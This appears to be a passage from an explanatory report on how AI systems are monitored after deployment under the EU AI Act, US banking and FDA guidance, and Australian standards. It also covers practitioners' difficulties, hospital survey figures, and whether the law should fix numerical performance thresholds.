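The EU's AI Act puts its main monitoring duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. *Article 72*, published by the AI Act Service Desk as amended in 2026, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the effort must be proportionate to the risk.

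One of those requirements, in Article 15, is an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number, but the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and that figure is an obvious baseline for monitoring. A provider that expects problems has a reason to state a low figure, although customers who compare products will push it to state a higher one.

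The provider must also have a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The amended Act instead requires the Commission to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. Legislators also postponed the duties themselves, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. If the Commission issues the guidance on the day of its deadline, makers of hiring software will have three months to turn the template into a working plan.

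Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short when problems take a long time to detect. In the earlier CT example, a hospital needed 240 days to detect a serious decline that affected a tenth of its patients. If it had kept logs for only six months, it would have deleted the first two months of them by then.

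Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents.

Such deadlines suit events that somebody notices. If a hiring tool unlawfully disadvantages women, the 15-day period may never begin unless someone compares selection rates. Rao and colleagues cite research on the same problem in incident reporting generally.

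### US banking

American banks have had official advice on managing their models since 2011, when a letter known as SR 11-7 recommended reviewing each model at least once a year. In April 2026 the three federal banking regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, how often a bank monitors a model depends on the kind of model, the data available and how much the bank relies on it.

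Banks compare a model's output with what happened, for example, predicted loan defaults with actual ones. If the errors keep falling outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The regulators do not suggest any thresholds.

A bank could therefore choose a threshold so lenient that its models never breach it. The main safeguard is what the regulators call effective challenge, in which experts independent of a model's developers examine the model critically and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. This depends on the bank employing such people and listening to them. The regulators also advise banks to consider their models together, because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

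The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if the bank's poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to models a bank buys as well as those it builds, even though a vendor may refuse to share the code or data.

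The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a language model that answers the bank's customers. The bank must design its own controls for the language model, even though a chatbot's answers are much harder to score than loan predictions.

### Medical AI in the United States

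The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet finalised its advice on monitoring medical AI. In a January 2025 draft, it advised that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. MedTech Dive reports that an official from the agency's device centre has since told a conference that it still plans a final version. The FDA has put that version on its B-list of planned guidance, which it will publish if resources allow.

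The FDA is still gathering views on what to measure. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reported that the agency was inviting comments until 1 December 2025 on how to detect and deal with changes in the performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Its questions covered six areas, including performance metrics and the triggers for a response, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

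The law already requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route.

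*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found much of the information missing, vague or wrong. The database had nothing on some of the main risks of AI devices, such as whether the training data represented the patients. The database also collects individual events, which cannot show that a device's error rate has risen.

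A manufacturer can commit to performance requirements through a predetermined change control plan, in which it and the FDA agree on future changes to a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes within the plan do not need a new application, provided the device stays safe and effective. The requirements apply to the planned changes, so they may not cover a decline in the performance of software that nobody has updated.

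Some tools are leaving the FDA's oversight altogether. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the agency is relaxing its control of tools whose analysis and recommendations a clinician can review independently. Hospitals that use these tools will have to rely more on their own monitoring.

### Australian government agencies

*Statement 38* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI contains twelve criteria for agencies that use it. Agencies must test their systems periodically after deployment, monitor performance and drift against predefined metrics, and make sure operators understand when, why and how to intervene. The criteria don't specify any numbers or intervals.

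The standard's monitoring requirements are unusually broad, however. Agencies must monitor how well people and the system work together, and the standard suggests observing users in real time as well as surveying them. Agencies must also look for unintended consequences, for example by checking whether certain groups are not using the system. Sampling outputs could not reveal this, because people who don't use the system generate no outputs. An agency would have to compare the system's users with the population it serves.

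### What practitioners find difficult

Regulators who let organisations choose their own metrics and thresholds are relying on them to know how. Rao and colleagues' report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, suggests that many experts are unsure. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

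- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- human factors, such as how people interact with it
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts on people and society

One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. Some were unsure what to measure, or what to do once a monitor had detected an anomaly. They also lacked good ground truth, and some effects take so long to appear that an organisation must collect and link records for years.

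Logs were also a problem, because an AI system may run on many servers and call several outside services, each with its own records. An engineer may need to combine logs from all of them to reconstruct how the system produced one bad answer. When many AI agents work at once, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment.

Even when logs are complete, the organisation that needs them may not have them. Providers often don't know how customers use a model unless the customers tell them, and deployers can't see inside the model or know what an outside application does with their data. When employees use personal accounts for work, their employer's logs and policies don't cover those conversations. EU law partly addresses these gaps by requiring deployers to inform providers, but privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent a company from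 sharing its logs.

Participants also described weak incentives. Some customers will not pay extra for monitoring, so developers have little reason to build it. Companies gain nothing by reporting their own incidents, and disclosure can expose them to lawsuits. Human review is expensive, and qualified staff are hard to find. One participant complained of waiting months for approval, even for studies exempt from full ethical review. Another asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when so many had failed to comply.

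These are opinions, and they cannot show how common any of the problems is. The organisers invited people to the two smaller workshops for their knowledge of monitoring, and found the papers mostly through suggestions and citations. Organisations that do no monitoring probably had few participants. Human factors made up a larger share of the participants' discussion than of the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, but the difference could also reflect who attended.

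### How many organisations monitor

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread. It comes from a review of the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, in which 62 summaries (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

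A manufacturer can have a monitoring plan without such a study and may not mention the plan in a public summary. The 9% therefore describes only what the documents disclosed, and the true share of tools with a plan could be much higher. A written plan would also not prove that anyone was carrying it out.

More recently, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found that 16.7% reported a predetermined change control plan. This does not update the 9%, because a plan for changing a device is different from a study of its performance. It also found that fewer than a fifth of the devices had complete published figures for sensitivity and specificity, so hospitals that bought the others would have had no full published baseline.

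The second figure concerns hospitals. Conteh and colleagues report that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, which suggests that more than four in ten did not. They took the number from Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, who analysed a survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief on the same survey, give the full breakdown for the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI:

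| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction, 2024 | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| All or most models | 58% |
| Some or few models | 20% |
| Don't know | 18% |

That leaves only about 3% of the hospitals, so very few reported no monitoring. The larger concern is the 18% where the respondent, typically the chief information officer, did not know.

Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI checked at least some models for accuracy in 2023, and 73% checked for bias. Conteh and colleagues cite a study in which 47.4% of hospitals did not check their models' accuracy and 51.4% did not check for bias. The results nearly agree if that study counted hospitals without predictive AI, which made up 34% of all hospitals in 2023. A fifth of the other 66% did not report checking accuracy, and adding them to the 34% gives 47% of all hospitals. The same calculation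 for bias gives 52%.

The survey could make hospitals look better than they are. Only 51% of them responded in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent. Both teams gave more weight to under-represented kinds of hospital, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, hospitals without staff to look after their models may also lack staff to complete the survey.

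The question also combined monitoring with evaluation, so a hospital that checked a model once, a month after launch, could have answered yes. The published results do not show how often hospitals checked, what they compared the results with, or whether they acted on them, so the 58% could include hospitals that had set no thresholds.

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, and the share that did so for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. The share that checked at least one model hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from hospitals extending their checks to more models. Whether monitoring also increased is unknown, because the 2023 survey did not cover it.

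In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter of hospitals named four. Several reviewers may catch more faults than one, but each may also leave the work to the others, as Gaube and colleagues feared in their hiring example. Huang and colleagues also found that 16.8% of hospitals were unsure who had developed their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier, though a change in the questionnaire may explain part of the rise. A hospital that does not know who built a model cannot easily report a fault to the provider.

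### Whether the law should fix a number

One argument for legal limits is that banks now set their own thresholds. Suppose one bank reviews its loan model when defaults exceed the forecast by 10%, and another waits until they exceed it by 50%. Both follow the American guidance, but an outsider who knew only that neither had breached its threshold could not tell which model was better. A common limit would make the results comparable, and a regulator could enforce it without first arguing about which threshold the bank should have chosen.

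Common rules would also help organisations that cannot write their own. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that standard assessments create consistent expectations and make systems comparable, and that many organisations lack the resources to design their own. Their framework standardises the questions outside assessors ask and how they rate an organisation's practices. After trying it on a system that tags business documents and another that allocates housing help, they concluded that assessors need some flexibility. Their work supports common procedures more than common performance limits.

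The main argument against fixed numbers is that uses differ. American banking regulators note that a practice that works for one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. Even for the same model, the same limit can produce false alarms at different rates. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that 2% of loans will default, and the law requires a review whenever defaults exceed the forecast by more than 10%. If defaults are independent, a bank with 10,000 loans would have a false alarm in about 7% of years, and a bank with 1,000 loans in about 28%. Numbers can also become outdated. According to one paper that Rao and colleagues cite, today's AI standards are likely to be insufficient within a year.

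Workshop participants also objected that when people come under pressure to meet a measure, it stops being a good guide to what it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, the software in the Medica audit found 96 of 112 bleeds, or 86%. If the law required 90%, the provider could set the software to reject poor-quality scans. If those scans contained ten of the bleeds, and the software had found only two of them, it would now find 94 of the remaining 102. Its sensitivity would rise to 92% and satisfy the law, although it would find two fewer bleeds than before. The law could prevent this by counting bleeds on rejected scans as missed, which would lower the figure to 84%. Legislators would have to foresee such tricks or let a regulator update the definition.

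A legal limit can also discourage careful checking. Suppose the law sets a minimum sensitivity of 88% and penalises only shortfalls that are statistically significant at the 5% level. A hospital whose tool finds 84% of bleeds has an 80% chance of failing if it checks 445 bleeds, but only about a 17% chance if it checks 50, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by checking fewer. A law with a numerical limit therefore needs to set a minimum sample size, and small hospitals might have to pool their data to reach it.

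These objections apply most strongly to a single limit for every use. Within one use, such as breast screening, professions already work with numerical ranges, and pairing a detection rate with a recall rate makes each harder to manipulate. The law could also fix how to measure performance and require organisations to publish the result, while leaving regulators in each field to set the acceptable level. New York City's hiring law fixes the measure and requires publication, but it sets no pass mark for the city to enforce.
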